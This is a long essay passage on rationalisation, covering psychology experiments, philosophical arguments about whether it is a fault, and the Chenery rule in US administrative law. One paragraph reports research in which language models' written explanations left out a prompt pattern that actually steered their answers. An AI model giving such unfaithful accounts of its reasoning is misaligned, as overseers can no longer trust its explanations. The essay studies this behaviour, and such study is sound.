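Another approach is to vary something that should make no difference and see whether people's reasons change with it. Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner did this in 2002 with college applications, in an experiment that Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe. Some applicants had high scores in the national entrance tests and a mediocre school record, and others had the reverse. Photographs showed some applicants as Black and others as White. Participants who had earlier scored high on a measure of aversive racism, a kind of prejudice that most people who have it would disown, tended to rate applicants lower when they were Black.

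The participants also ranked how much different criteria should matter in admissions. The more prejudiced participants tended to rank test scores as more important when the Black applicant had poor test scores and excellent school results, and school results as more important when the Black applicant had high test scores and mediocre school results. The less prejudiced participants did not show this pattern. Either ranking is reasonable, so a single admissions officer who gave it would not arouse suspicion. Only a comparison of the groups reveals the problem, because a settled view about what predicts success at college would not depend on which qualification a Black applicant lacked.

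This is much closer to rationalisation in the strict sense than the stocking experiment was, since the distorting factor seems to have affected the reasons as well as the choice. It is less clear whether the reasons came after the judgement. Participants ranked the criteria after assessing the applicants, so they may have marked an applicant down and then looked for a principle to justify the mark. But prejudice could also have made the applicant's weaker qualification stand out from the beginning, in which case the criteria did help to produce the low rating and the participants reported them accurately. Fixing the criteria before seeing any applicants would be a remedy in either case. Because the evidence comes from averages, it doesn't show that any particular participant rationalised.

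In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral dilemmas to 324 professional philosophers, who might be expected to hold their principles more firmly than others, and to 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside universities. Some of the dilemmas were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, a bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push someone into its path. Most people find switching more acceptable than pushing, but those who read the push case first are more inclined to judge the two alike.

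The order of the cases affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as it affected everyone else's. Afterwards the researchers asked about general principles, including the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. This doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than switching. The order in which philosophers had read the cases substantially influenced whether they endorsed the related principles, so their principles had followed verdicts that themselves depended on the order of the cases.

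The philosophers' inference from verdict to principle may have been sound. Many moral philosophers recommend adjusting principles to fit firm judgements about cases, and judgements to fit principles, until the two agree. A philosopher who finds two cases equally bad has some reason to doubt a principle that separates them. But the philosophers presumably didn't know that the order of the questions had influenced their verdict, so they gave it more weight than it deserved, much as Dana would if she relied on her old excuse when judging Julio. In a further study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of a case before answering. The effect of order was no smaller for them, or for participants who claimed expertise on the question at issue.

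Researchers must infer from outside whether a person's reasons came before the conclusion, but with AI language models they can also examine the internal processing. Many models write out steps of reasoning before they answer. On some tasks, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity just before it writes the first step can predict the final answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

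So stated reasoning can come after something that already favours the answer, and can omit what favoured it. But an answer that can often be predicted isn't necessarily settled. The steps may still change it, as when someone checks a hunch by doing the sum, and models often do better on hard problems when they write the steps out. The experiments also don't show that a model wants a conclusion or sincerely accepts its reasons, so they are better evidence about whether the answer or the reasoning comes first than about rationalisation.

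### Beliefs changed to fit an act

If a researcher gets people to act against their opinions, any resulting change in those opinions must come after the act. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, predicts such changes. Festinger thought that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and look for ways to remove the inconsistency. Students who have written an essay in favour of a policy they oppose can't unwrite it, but they can come to oppose the policy less. If the experimenter made them write it, that explains what they did, and they should feel less need to change their opinion.

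This last prediction separates dissonance from a simpler explanation, that people who spend ten minutes thinking of arguments for a policy may find some of them convincing. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper seemed to confirm it in 1983. They had students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus write essays. Those who argued for the ban after being reminded that they could refuse changed their opinions much more than those simply told to argue for it. Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 2.40, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large, but each group had only ten students.

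Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this kind of experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 participants and analysed data from 3,822 after exclusions. Most laboratories asked students about a rise in tuition fees. Some students wrote in favour of it after a reminder that they were free to decline, some were told to write in favour of it, and some wrote about a neutral topic. Students who received the reminder felt clearly freer to refuse.

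Being free to refuse made no detectable difference to the students' opinions. The two groups who had argued for higher fees ended up with almost identical attitudes (d = −0.03). But those who had freely argued for the rise viewed it more favourably than students who had written on a neutral topic (d = 0.26), so arguing against one's own view does seem to shift it a little. Students who had written against their own opinion also reported feeling more conflicted, as Festinger would have expected, but among those with a free choice, the most conflicted were the least favourable to the fee rise. If discomfort drove the change, one might expect the opposite, although the students most opposed to higher fees would presumably also feel worst about defending them.

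Researchers then debated why no effect of choice had been found. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that even students who had no reminder rated their freedom around the middle of the scale, so perhaps they too felt free enough to experience dissonance. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer, Linner and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the same data using how free the students said they felt instead of which instructions they had received. Among students who had argued against their own view, only those who reported a high degree of freedom moved towards the position they had defended.

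The replication team answered both points. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, found nine earlier studies whose low-choice participants had felt even freer than theirs, and whose results researchers had still taken to support the theory. They also noted that the reanalysis compares students who differed in more than how free they felt. Someone with a strong objection to higher fees might both feel less free while writing and be harder to persuade, without the feeling of freedom having any effect on the persuasion. This seems to me a reasonable doubt about the reanalysis, but

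 it doesn't show that the reanalysis is wrong, and only an experiment that gave some students almost no sense of choice would settle the matter.

Sleegers and colleagues were also wary of explanations that critics thought of after seeing the result. They listed roughly a hundred earlier experiments of this kind, most with fewer than 25 people in each group. They asked whether anyone would have objected to the length of the essays, or to the study taking place during the pandemic, if the study had found the expected effect. Their question is close to Schwitzgebel and Ellis's Test B for rationalisation. The replication team accepts that a late objection may still be correct, but it needs evidence of its own.

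Critics have also challenged Festinger's most famous evidence. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers. Neither came. Martin then announced a message, later known as the Christmas message, that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided.

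Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes nearly all of this, using Festinger's newly unsealed papers and magazines of the time. (Thomas Kelly is an independent scholar, not the Princeton epistemologist of the same name.) The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due, through press releases, magazine articles and long sessions with visiting teenagers. It broke up soon after the prophecy failed. The researchers had also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the crucial night he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and left the house, then came back and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the Christmas message.

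The book can hardly be treated as an observation of how believers behave when left alone, and its claim about increased recruiting looks wrong. It is less clear what became of the beliefs. Kelly concedes that members held to them for some days, that no record shows Martin's chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, formally recanting, and that all three continued to believe in messages from aliens. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that their commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. As part of the evidence that they gave up the prophecy, Kelly cites Martin telling a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Charles Laughead suggesting that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. They had dropped the original prediction, but these remarks look very much like reasons found afterwards for not having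 been entirely mistaken.

Other evidence from outside the laboratory also counts against the theory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint, reviews studies of military conscription, hazing in American student fraternities and failed prophecies, and concludes that people don't generally come to value what they were made to do or suffered for. On present evidence, people's opinions can move towards what they have argued for, but it is doubtful that people change their opinions to justify a free choice.

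### Whether better reasoners rationalise more

A person who is good at arguing is likely to be good at defending a conclusion they already hold. Philip, the slave-owning professor, got better at defending his with every year of education. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that neither academic intelligence nor philosophical expertise protects against rationalisation, and that both might increase it. They think people are especially prone to rationalise about moral and philosophical questions, because they care about the answers, they rarely learn from experience that they are wrong, and their arguments may depend on what merely seems plausible.

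The best-known experiment on this is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by the legal scholar Dan Kahan with Ellen Peters and colleagues. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The correct answer is that users were more likely to get worse, because only about 75% of them improved, compared with about 84% of non-users. At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers got this version right more often, whatever their politics.

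Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures for cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public. Liberals did better when the right answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when it was that the ban increased crime. The gap was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues proposed that numerate people use their skill selectively. They stop if their first impression of the numbers gives the answer they would like, and otherwise work out the percentages and discover that the impression was wrong. On this account, less numerate people can't do the same because they can't find the right answer in either case.

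Later studies have not supported this explanation. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, did not reproduce the finding that numerate people are more partisan. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reached the conclusion in their title, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. If these results are right, skill with numbers doesn't make people's political bias worse. It doesn't seem to cure the bias either, so a partisan's cleverness is still no reason to trust them.

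It is also unclear whether these experiments measure motivated reasoning. Liberals and conservatives want different answers about handguns, but they also expect different answers, and it can be reasonable to examine an unexpected result more closely. The reader who suspected the ice-cream study did this without rationalising.

Honest readers can reach very different judgements of the same study. Suppose a study reports that a ban increased crime. A sound study would report the right direction 90% of the time, and a worthless one only 50%. Ann and Bob both start out thinking it equally likely that this study is sound or worthless, but Ann is 90% sure that bans reduce crime and Bob is 90% sure that they increase it. By Ann's estimate, a sound study had only an 18% chance of giving this result (0.1 × 0.9 if she is wrong about bans, plus 0.9 × 0.1 if she is right and the study errs). A worthless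 study had a 50% chance. So Ann should now think it about 26% likely that the study is sound, since 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.50) is about 0.26. The same calculation for Bob gives about 62%. Each may think the other is making excuses, although neither has been influenced by what they want to be true.

Kahan's task partly avoids this difficulty, because it asked what the table showed, not whether it was right, and the correct reading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about guns. But expectations can still affect how carefully people check. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change what people want to be true without changing what they think is likely, or the reverse, and political party affects both. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that being quick to assume other people are rationalising can be a way of rationalising one's dismissal of their views. This warning also applies to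 readers of such research.

### Reasons that people did not want

People sometimes reason their way to conclusions they dislike, so reasoning doesn't only defend conclusions. In the standard review of motivated reasoning, Kunda (1990) argued that people try to build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and give up the conclusion they want when they can't. In one study she reviewed, students were led to believe that either extraverts or introverts do better academically, and they came to see more of the favoured trait in themselves. But most of them were extraverted, and when they thought introversion was an advantage, they described themselves as less extraverted, not as introverts. Their memories of themselves limited how far their wishes could change their self-descriptions.

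In Royzman and colleagues' last set of interviews, two of the students had condemned Julie and Mark while holding that an act is wrong only if it harms someone and accepting that nobody was harmed. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, one withdrew her condemnation and the other gave up the principle. Two cases are weak evidence, but the first student changed her judgement because her own views were inconsistent, which Haidt's model treats as unusual.

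Arguments can also persuade people to act against their own interests. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond should also give up luxuries to save children far away, because distance makes no moral difference. Well-off readers have a motive to reject this argument and can easily find excuses to do so. Yet it persuaded some people in a contest Schwitzgebel held for arguments that would lead people to give to charity. Participants who read the winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Singer, gave roughly $4 of a possible $10 bonus, compared with roughly $2.60 among those who read no argument for giving.

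The stakes there were small, but a larger study looked at what students bought. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 university students to classes on either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Students read an article, could watch a video and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among students who had discussed eating meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while among the others it stayed at 52%.

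The researchers could not tell which part of the teaching made the difference. The video might have done it by provoking disgust or pity, and Haidt could say that the class set off new intuitions. He could say much the same of the drowning child, since the argument depends on readers feeling at once that they would have to save the child. But that feeling alone would only lead someone to rescue a child drowning in front of them. To conclude that they should also send money abroad, readers have to compare the two cases, look for a difference that would excuse them, and fail to find one they can take seriously.

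## Whether rationalisation is a fault

A well-off reader who would rather not send money abroad may look for a flaw in Singer's drowning child argument and find a real one. The argument then fails, and it is hard to see why the reader's motive should matter. Some philosophers and psychologists have argued from cases like this that rationalisation does little harm, and a few have argued that it does some good.

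### The argument that origins don't matter

Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider a defence of rationalisation among professional philosophers, which they don't accept. It runs roughly as follows:

1. How well reasons support a conclusion doesn't depend on why anyone looked for them.
2. Critics can tell good reasons from bad ones without knowing why anyone looked for them, so bad reasons will soon fall and good ones will survive.
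3. So reasons that people find after reaching a conclusion are worth as much as reasons that led them to it.

The defence uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone comes to think of a claim and what supports it. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Karl Popper had argued four years earlier that how a scientist comes up with a theory is a question for psychology, and that the logic of science concerns only how scientists test it. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was not evidence for this structure, but benzene's six carbon atoms do form a ring, which explained, among other things, why replacing any one of its hydrogen atoms gives the same compound.

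The first premise is true, which is why a sound criticism of Kant remains sound when Mitchell adopts it out of dislike. Hypotheses that researchers have fitted to data they had already seen are a complication.

The second premise works best for a mathematical proof. In the discussion below *Against the Bottom Line*, an essay on the website LessWrong, a reader remarked that a proof is no less correct because someone found it by trying to prove the theorem. Anyone with the training can check each step, and wanting the theorem to be true doesn't make an invalid step valid. Another reader added that if someone tries hard to prove a claim and fails, people who know about the attempt should become less confident in the claim.

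Few arguments outside mathematics are like this, because most contain a step that somebody has to find plausible. Schwitzgebel and Ellis quote the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's observation that a rationaliser's motive affects their sense of what is plausible. The preference that started the search for reasons therefore also affects how the rationaliser judges the reasons they find. Kekulé's dream, by contrast, did not affect whether a ring fitted the known compounds.

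Other people's judgement corrects for this only if they don't share the preference. In 1797 Kant argued that women and servants should not have the vote because their existence is "only inherence", meaning roughly that they depend on someone else. Schwitzgebel and Ellis speculate that prejudice led Kant to some of his conclusions and that he fitted the arguments to them afterwards. If so, his critics were badly placed to notice. They could check whether the conclusion followed from the premises, but they had to use their own judgement to decide whether dependence is a good reason to deny someone a vote, and most of the men who read Kant had grown up with the same assumptions. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that a community full of rationalisers would reject only the weak arguments, especially if most of its members lean the same way.

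### Writing the conclusion first

*Against the Bottom Line* replies to Yudkowsky's story of the two boxes. Its author reports being unable to argue as the curious inquirer does, because an argument needs a conclusion to aim at. The author first reaches a conclusion by intuition, then looks for reasoning to support it and checks that reasoning, and may change or discard the conclusion as a result. On this account the harm comes from biased checking. People stop checking too early when an argument favours their conclusion. If they do find it defective, they look for a better argument for the same conclusion, but they don't do the same for the alternatives.

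Several readers replied that a conclusion isn't a bottom line in Yudkowsky's sense if one is still prepared to reject it, and the author conceded the point. Both sides could then agree that it is normal to start from a guess.

The author also called the search for supporting reasons "comparatively harmless". That seems too generous, because Mitchell could honestly check every criticism in his commentary without ever looking for a reply to any of them. One reader's remedy was to write down both the conclusion and its opposite before becoming committed, then argue for each.

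Another reader described doing this by accident. The reader had to make an important decision that events would probably never prove right or wrong, so they picked an option more or less at random and spent hours defending it to imaginary relatives and colleagues. Defending it was so exhausting that the reader tried the other option, found it easier to defend, and was persuaded. But the reader noticed that imagining the disapproval of friends and family favoured the less shameful choice, which may not have been the better one.

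### Four costs

Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that rationalising may make people happier and more persuasive. But they argue that it damages people's beliefs in four ways, and that this damage outweighs any benefit to those beliefs.

People who search for and weigh evidence in a biased way end up too confident, even when they are right. This matters most when they have to act. If the evidence justifies a juror in being 80% sure that a defendant is guilty, which is too little to convict, but dislike of the defendant makes the juror 97% sure, the juror will vote to convict. Overconfidence also affects how people treat later evidence. Ann and Bob judged the same study differently only because they started with different expectations, so if Ann had rationalised her way to hers, even an honest judgement of the study would have carried the error forward.

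Rationalisation also blocks criticism by others. When people give their real reasons for a belief, a critic can change their minds without having a view on whether the belief is true. Suppose someone says the stock market will rise tomorrow because a man on television predicted it. A critic who has no idea what the market will do can still point out that this is a poor reason. If the believer really relied on the prediction, the criticism should make them less sure. If they believe it because they own shares, they will give another reason instead. Ellis and Schwitzgebel think most people know this frustration from arguments about politics, or about whose turn it is to do something unpleasant.

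The same thing happens when people criticise themselves. If Dana thought again and admitted that the wet newspapers were a weak excuse, she would still not have examined her wish for the money.

However, both kinds of blocked criticism are a matter of degree. If Dana would have given in once she ran out of excuses, a friend patient enough to refute them all could have changed her mind.

The remaining harm is distrust. Because of the bias blind spot, people notice rationalisation in others more readily than in themselves. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine Sara, who sees that Camila is rationalising and trusts her less. Camila, unaware that she is rationalising, thinks Sara is. When Sara learns this, she trusts Camila even less. Camila notices, and their distrust grows until each underestimates what she could learn from the other. Strictly, this harm comes from suspecting rationalisation, since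 two people who were both reasoning honestly could start the same cycle if each wrongly suspected the other.

### Stubborn advocates

A bias that is bad for one person's beliefs may be good for a group's. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also set out this argument, citing the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Helen Longino. If every psychologist followed the overall weight of the evidence, nobody might develop an unpopular theory far enough to find out whether it was right. Someone who believes in the theory regardless of the evidence will give it the best defence available.

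According to Cushman's summary of their 2011 article, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that people evolved the capacity to reason mainly to change other people's minds, and that most reasoning is therefore a kind of rationalisation. This would explain why people collect arguments for their own side. In a discussion this can even be efficient, since each side makes the best case for its own view and examines the other's critically.

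In a commentary on Cushman's article, Altay and Mercier argue that rationalisations mainly protect people's reputations. People who give a reason for what they did also tell others what they value and how they will act in future, and others will think worse of them if they then act differently. Altay and Mercier cite a study in which having to justify a choice made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. Both groups moved towards what the people around them would find easy to accept.

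These theories may well explain why people rationalise, but they offer only a limited defence of rationalisation. A group gains from advocates if they disagree and if enough listeners can judge the arguments fairly. Neither condition holds when a whole group rationalises together. The psychologist Jesse Graham, another commentator, gives the example of manifest destiny, the nineteenth-century doctrine that white Americans were meant to spread across the continent. Critics have described it as a rationalisation of slavery and the killing of Native Americans, and the people with most reason to dispute it had no say.

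The group also needs someone to work on the unpopular theory, but that person need not be overconfident about it. A psychologist who gives a theory a 20% chance of being true can still spend ten years on it because nobody else will, and can tell colleagues those odds. Defence lawyers routinely argue for clients whose innocence they doubt. Perhaps sincere believers work harder, and if they work much harder, their overconfidence may do the group more good than harm, but none of these arguments shows that they do work much harder.

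### Learning from one's own actions

Cushman defends rationalisation as useful to the individual, even when there is nobody to persuade. He asks why people invent reasons for something they have done and then come to believe them. If every action resulted from either sound reasoning or a mistake, the habit would be purely harmful. Someone who wants a cookie, believes the cookies are in the kitchen and wanders into the living room by mistake would make a second mistake by concluding that the cookies are in the living room, or that they didn't want one after all.

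But people also act from instinct, habit and social norms, none of which involves working out what to do from beliefs and desires. These influences are useful on the whole. Natural selection shaped people's instincts, many habits formed because the actions brought rewards, and norms that served people badly were less likely to last. An action can therefore reflect information about the world that the person acting doesn't have as a belief.

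The way to extract this information, on Cushman's account, is to ask which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational. Psychologists call this inverse planning when they study how people read one another's minds. A planner starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do, while an observer sees what someone did and works back to the beliefs and desires that probably led to it. In the notation of probability, where the vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to":

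P(beliefs and desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

The last term is how probable the beliefs and desires were before the observer saw the action, and it keeps out silly explanations. Cushman imagines someone who recoils from a snake without knowing that snakes can be dangerous. The belief that snakes fire crossbows would explain the recoil just as well as the belief that they bite, but it was far less probable to begin with.

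Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back. The infant does this from instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. Suppose the infant then asks, in effect, what would have made pulling back sensible, and starts with a probability of 0.2 that edges are dangerous. A planner who thought edges dangerous would pull back 90% of the time, and one who thought them harmless would do so 10% of the time. This gives weights of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for dangerous and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for harmless, so the probability that edges are dangerous rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.69. These figures are illustrative, and he thinks people may use much simpler methods that give roughly the same results.

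The infant's new belief is false as an explanation of why it pulled back, since it did so by instinct. But what it believes about edges is true, which is why Cushman calls rationalisation a "useful fiction". Instinct makes the infant pull back, but a child who also believes that heights are dangerous can work out that a baby brother shouldn't be left near one.

The inference goes right because natural selection favoured an instinct that responds to real danger. Dana, by contrast, would have wanted the $20 just as much whether or not she was entitled to it. If she had asked what would make it reasonable to keep the money, and believed the answer, she would have learned nothing about right and wrong. This also suggests that the infant doesn't rationalise in the strict sense, because its instinct is good evidence of danger and so is not a distorting factor.

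### What else people extract

The journal published Cushman's article with more than two dozen commentaries, many of them critical. Tierney and Uhlmann, in *Quantifying the prevalence and adaptiveness of behavioral rationalizations*, object that people also extract their prejudices when they rationalise. In a 2009 experiment they describe, participants considered whether to sacrifice some people to save others. The race of the people to be sacrificed affected whether participants said that such choices should depend on the consequences or that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Participants then applied the same principle to a second case in which the race was different. Cushman would expect a principle adopted in this way to guide later judgements, but this one preserved a racial bias.

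Tierney and Uhlmann also cite a study of hiring in which people who rationalised their decisions discriminated more by gender and thought themselves more objective. They doubt that such people would welcome the influence of their prejudices if they knew about it.

Ellis and Schwitzgebel complain that Cushman has left out the typical, harmful kind of rationalisation, and point out that excuses can come before an act and license it. Dana, for example, found her excuse before she walked off with the money. D'Cruz stresses the harm that excuses can do to the person who makes them. One of his examples is a man who hides his credit card debts from his wife and tells himself that the truth would only upset her. The philosopher Frank Ramsey compared beliefs to a map by which people steer. If the man holds a false belief because it comforts him, he will plan badly and may lose the marriage he wanted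 to keep.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford and two psychologists, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka, find a problem even when the instinct is sound. In their example, a person's instincts contribute to a decision to walk the dog along the road instead of the river, and the person explains the choice by concluding that they are afraid of the river. The next day they have both the instincts and the fear. If they again infer a fear from the choice, the fear will grow, although nothing new has happened at the river. The infant's calculation has the same fault. If the infant pulled back from the same edge a second time and repeated the calculation, the probability of danger would rise from 0.69 to about 0.95, even though the same instinct caused both retreats and the second adds almost no evidence.

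The same three commentators had found that people judge a child left alone to be in more danger if the parent has gone to meet a lover than if the parent has gone to work, even though the child's circumstances are the same. Disapproval of the parent changed a factual belief without making it more accurate.

Other critics doubt that people rationalise their actions much. The psychologist Tom Stafford and, in a separate commentary, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer note that preferences in the experiment on holiday destinations moved by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Long-term studies that Tierney and Uhlmann cite found that attitudes predict later behaviour far better than behaviour predicts later attitudes. Dahl and Waltzer also checked one of Cushman's examples, a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood during pregnancy. Cushman wrote that most mothers avoid the food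 simply because of the taboo, and might learn from their own avoidance that it is dangerous. But when the researchers who studied the taboo interviewed the women, most already believed that the food could harm their babies.

### Cushman's reply

In his response, Cushman accepted that there are at least two kinds of rationalisation. Using terms from one of the commentaries, he called the kind Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe "self-serving" and the kind he had described himself "self-benefitting". He agreed that the self-serving kind is closer to what people usually mean by "rationalisation", and that it generally makes reasoning worse. He thought it had been a mistake to use one name for both.

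Cushman answered the objection that choices have only tiny effects on preferences by pointing to how psychologists produce those effects. To be sure that a choice has changed a preference, they trick people into choices that reveal nothing about their preferences, such as a holiday destination that a computer picked at random. Participants who learn little from such a choice are reasoning well. Someone in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece and is trying to work out why may have much more to learn. Cushman also denied that rationalisation has to be common to be important, comparing it to sleep, a few hours of which improve many hours of waking life.

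This explains why the experiments might have missed a large effect, but it isn't evidence that there is one. The most direct support in the commentaries comes from Wim De Neys, who studies reasoning with problems like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Some people give the right answer immediately and can explain it only after thinking further. These later reasons are good, but nothing irrelevant made them favour 5 cents, so they are like the mathematician who guesses a theorem and then proves it.

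Cushman's argument is therefore a good defence of finding reasons afterwards for actions that had a reliable source, but it doesn't defend Dana. Cushman half conceded this by remarking that he should perhaps have called the article "Self-Reflection Is Useful". He left open whether making excuses depends on the same mental mechanism as learning from one's own habits and instincts. If it does, a person who trained themselves out of making excuses might also learn less from their habits and instincts. He also granted that instincts and norms that suited the past may suit the present badly, and that a tradition can be useful to its followers and still be morally abhorrent.

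### Living up to an excuse

Summers finds two benefits in rationalisation that don't require the original action to have had a reliable source. One is that it helps people work out which reasons are good ones to act on, because they are under pressure to be consistent. Suppose a man walks to work because he has missed the bus, and tells himself and his colleagues that he does it for the environment. The next time he is about to drive somewhere he could walk, he has to act on this reason or admit that he doesn't accept it. Either way, he has to think about whether it is a good reason.

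The other benefit arises when several options are permissible and none is the right one. A woman who became a gardener because a job happened to be available may say that she has always wanted to work outdoors. If she then chooses a house, friends and holidays to match, she will have made the story largely true, and her life will have a pattern it might otherwise have lacked.

The benefit of consistency depends on how people resolve the conflict. The man might start walking more, or he might find an excuse for driving. Participants in the 2009 experiment were also consistent, and they extended a principle they had adopted because of someone's race. Dana was consistent when she decided that Julio could keep his extra change too. The outcome might have been different if the seller had one day kept too much of her money and told her that everyone does it. She would then have had to accept his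 excuse or give it up herself.

### Reasons that come too late

People affected by a US federal agency's decision can often challenge it in court, and by then the agency's lawyers may have thought of better reasons than the agency gave. Since 1943, courts have had to judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

The case that established the rule concerned a utility holding company called Federal, which was reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC was considering the plan, some of the company's managers bought its stock. *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, a 1946 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, recounts that the SEC approved an amended plan in 1941 over these managers' protests. Under that plan, they could not exchange the stock for shares in the new company and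 had to surrender it at cost plus 4% interest.

In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the SEC had given a bad reason for its order. The SEC had relied on principles that judges had developed about the duties of company managers, and those principles did not justify the order. The SEC might have been able to justify it with findings of its own, but the Court held that this was immaterial because the SEC had not made them.

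This rule is strange if origins don't matter. Stack (2007) points out that courts don't apply it elsewhere. The Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeals court may affirm a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. Some lawyers attribute the difference to distrust of what an agency's lawyers may think up, but Stack argues that this is only part of the explanation.

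Part of the explanation is who has the authority to judge the reasons. When a lower court has decided a question of law, the appeal judges can work out the answer for themselves. An agency's decision often depends on a judgement that Congress has left to the agency, such as how strictly to treat managers who trade during a reorganisation. Judges have no authority to make that judgement, so if the agency's lawyer offers a new reason in court, nobody with that authority has weighed it. The rule also has a practical purpose, because a court can't review a decision properly without knowing the agency's grounds.

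The same case shows that the rule can prolong a dispute without changing its outcome. The SEC reconsidered and again refused to let the managers exchange their stock, this time relying on its own experience and the law it administered. The managers won in the appeals court, but the dispute returned to the Supreme Court, which upheld the SEC in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). This left the managers in the same position as when the SEC had approved the amended plan nearly six years earlier.

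A sceptic could say that the SEC's second set of reasons was itself a rationalisation, since the SEC knew its earlier decision and had an obvious motive to repeat it. The rule can't prevent this, or stop officials from settling on a conclusion in private and composing the reasons before they announce it, because it controls only when an agency must have its reasons. Even so, an agency can't simply replace a refuted reason and keep its decision, as rationalisers usually can. If someone had refuted Dana's excuse about the wet newspapers, she could have offered another and kept the $20. An agency that can't defend its stated reasons loses the decision, and has to decide again and publish new reasons that people can challenge.

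## What makes a decision procedure rational

The *Chenery* rule controls when an agency must have its reasons, but officials can obey it and still decide badly. The rule leaves open which facts to look for, how much each should count and when to stop looking. Yudkowsky's curious inquirer faces the same questions. They are easier to handle if one asks separately which decision is right and how a person should find it.

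### Standards and procedures

A decision procedure is a method for making decisions, as distinct from a standard for judging which decisions are right. Moral philosophers used this distinction in debating act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever one would produce the most well-being. Critics objected that nobody could live by the theory because nobody can work out all the consequences of every possible act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for choosing them. A utilitarian can advise people to keep their promises without working out the consequences each time, if people who do this usually bring about more well-being than people who calculate. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views of this kind indirect utilitarianism.

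In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Herbert Simon described a similar split between economics and psychology. Economists called behaviour rational when it suited the person's goals in the circumstances, which Simon named substantive rationality. Psychologists called it rational when it came from appropriate deliberation, which he named procedural rationality. For example, someone who wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals can calculate it from the prices and contents of the available foods. A shopper with the same goal who bought exactly those foods by luck would be substantively but not procedurally rational.

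A standard is little help to people who have no way of meeting it. After the Second World War, some large American companies invited economists to spend a month or more in their offices. According to Simon, the economists found that managers had no use for the advice to expand production until the cost of one more unit equalled the income from it. The managers needed ways to estimate quantities like these, including how much an extra dollar of advertising would bring in.

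The best-known standard for decisions under uncertainty is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(option) = Σ P(state) × U(option, state)

The Σ means "add up over all possible states of the world". By this standard, the right decision is the option with the highest total.

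Suppose the inquirer has studied both boxes and has a credence of 0.6 that the diamond, worth £1,000, is in box B. The owners give up the auction and ask fixed prices of £500 for box B and £200 for box A. The inquirer can buy only one. If pounds stand in for utility, then:

EU(box B) = 0.6 × £500 − 0.4 × £500 = £100

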